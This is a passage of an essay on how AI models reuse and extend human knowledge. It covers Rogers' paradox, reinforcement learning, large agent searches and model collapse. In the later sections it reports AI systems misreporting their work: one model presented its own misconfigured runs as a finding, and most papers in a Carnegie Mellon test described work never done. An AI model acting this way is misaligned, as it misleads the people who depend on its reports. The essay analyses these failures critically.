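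The winning strategy, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Rogers' copiers can't tell a good behaviour from a bad one or a fresh answer from an old one. Published text allows some filtering of both kinds, since people mostly write down what worked and many documents carry a date.

But good copiers depended on others to search. The better a strategy had done in the tournament, the less a population using only that strategy tended to earn on average. In a follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (2011), the team found that heavy copying let populations hold more knowledge for longer, but also concentrated their activity on fewer behaviours.

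*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds an AI system that learns from the whole population at once. One danger, as in the chess experiments, is that pooling answers doesn't correct a mistake that most of the population shares. Suppose the snerdwumps are all behaving correctly when their environment changes, and one in six keeps learning for itself. After $n$ generations, a share of $1-(5/6)^n$ has the new answer, which is 17% after one generation, 42% after three and 52% after four. An AI that reported the previous generation's most common answer would therefore be wrong for four generations.

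The paper also covers the case where using an AI affects people's own ability to learn. In Rogers' model, if reliance on AI raised the cost of learning from 4 to 5, the average gain would fall to 5 and only one animal in nine would still learn for itself.

### Paying for a new search

Sometimes an answer that seems to be missing is already in the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI report suggests GPT‑5 is starting to ease scientists’ daily workloads* describes mathematicians who used GPT-5 to search for existing work on problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 found solutions that standard reviews had missed in long surveys, obscurely titled journals and German footnotes.

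The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, but mathematicians had no recorded answer to whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. The centre shrinks and speeds up, but the total energy stays finite.

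According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on the related Euler equations for about 50 hours. About 10,000 agents then found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, after exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

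That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. A person writing 20 words a minute without a break would take about 9,300 years to produce that much text. Anyone can now reuse the proof without repeating the work.

The agents also reused a great deal of earlier work, since they had learned their mathematics from text. They may have had a more specific hint too. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumors that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a related problem. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even a rumor without details can save work, because people learn from it which problems are worth attempting.

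Search can also be affordable when a problem is smaller and has a clear score. Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The score was the fraction of the performance gap that a method closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which could score each attempt and see partial progress, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

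### What reinforcement learning adds

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the human writing it first learned from. He compares this to AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then used reinforcement learning to find moves that looked like mistakes but proved groundbreaking.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is more sceptical. Its researchers, Yue and colleagues, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

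$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model, trained only on text, has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 48%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 99% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 80%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but often reduced the range of problems they could solve given many attempts, and the base models could already produce the solutions the trained models found. Training on a stronger model's solutions could add new patterns of reasoning.

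Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest and smallest where it was already strong. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are common in base models' training data, so both results may be right.

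*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that such training can go beyond the base model, if the problems come in a suitable order. To see why order might matter, suppose a solution needs three independent steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. If it first practises each step until it gets that step right 90% of the time, it will find the whole solution 73% of the time.

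Part of this disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would produce every possible solution. A test with a thousand attempts can't distinguish a solution the model would find once in a million tries from one it would effectively never find. The amortization picture depends on how much searching remained after the model learned from human text. If the base model already solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the people who wrote that text had done most of the searching, but if training has to build up to a one-in-a-million solution in stages, much of the searching is new.

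### Research without an answer key

Most research results can't be checked by a Lean program. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

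*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The models doing the research could propose promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

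This is consistent with the Navier–Stokes result, because Epoch allowed one attempt per task with no human help, while OpenAI paid for an enormous search on a problem where a proof is either valid or not. More attempts help only if something can pick out the best one. If a model rates its own mediocre report above a better one, having it write a hundred more would help little.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar test with harder problems. They gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set in the original research, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they had not done. Extra time didn't seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro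 averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra had the best results with a median of 1.3 hours. These results call for caution because Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the key ideas. According to the article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers said people came up with all the main ideas in their areas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in training on text had developed some solutions with a coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. This division of labour may not last, because OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

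### Models that stop at an early date

If a model learns only from text written before a certain date, researchers can compare its predictions with what people discovered afterwards. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in 2019 with a simple network trained on abstracts of materials science papers. The network represented words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. The researchers looked for materials near the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, and left out any that the papers had already linked to that use.

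They repeated this with text ending in different years. On average, one of the network's top 50 candidates was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as a thermoelectric within the next five years. The network had found useful connections that nobody had written down. But it could only rank materials already in the abstracts, and it couldn't measure whether any of them worked. It may also have been predicting what scientists would think to study next.

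Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Much of the material was already in print, including the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and the mathematics of curved spaces. The model would have to search and deliberate, but it might not need new observations. Other discoveries, such as how many moons Pluto has, would be out of reach however well it reasoned, because nothing written by 1911 contained the necessary evidence.

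A failure would be hard to interpret because there is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail only because it was poorly trained. A success would raise doubts too, because old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions and notes.

New games offer an easier version of the same test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that people have written about for years, and 35% in the sequel, released in 2026. Astra had much less advice to draw on for the sequel and still played reasonably well. Its higher win rate doesn't mean that it plays better without old advice, because the sequel's hardest level is easier, and top players win about 95% of the time there.

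### When machines write the record

As machines write more text, some of it will enter the training data of later models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a series of language models, each on text written by the one before it. The models got steadily worse, and rare information tended to disappear first.

Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes a million documents, the probability that none of them contains the fact is

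$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10^6}\Big)^{10^6} \approx 0.37$$

A model trained only on documents that omit a rare fact would have no way to learn it. A more common fact, such as one that appears in one document in a thousand, would almost certainly survive, so the record drifts towards what was already common.

Developers can avoid most of this by keeping the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied a simple statistical model trained repeatedly on its own output. If each round replaces the old data, the error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times the error after the first. If each round adds to the old data, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the error after the first. But old text preserves only what people knew when they wrote it, so someone still has to notice when the world changes.

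People seem to be writing less of this down. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, the source of many influential documents in Ruis and colleagues' study. Programmers save time by asking a chatbot privately, but later models can't learn from the exchange if nobody publishes it.

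Machines can also add to the record. Like Rogers' learners, the Navier–Stokes agents worked out a new answer that others can copy. But most of the Carnegie Mellon papers describe work that never happened. A model would still learn from them, although they break the first premise of the amortization picture. Critical learners do so well in the snerdwump example because checking takes them no effort. A computer can check a Lean proof on its own, but checking a plasma physics paper may require repeating the experiment, which can take as much work as finding the answer did.
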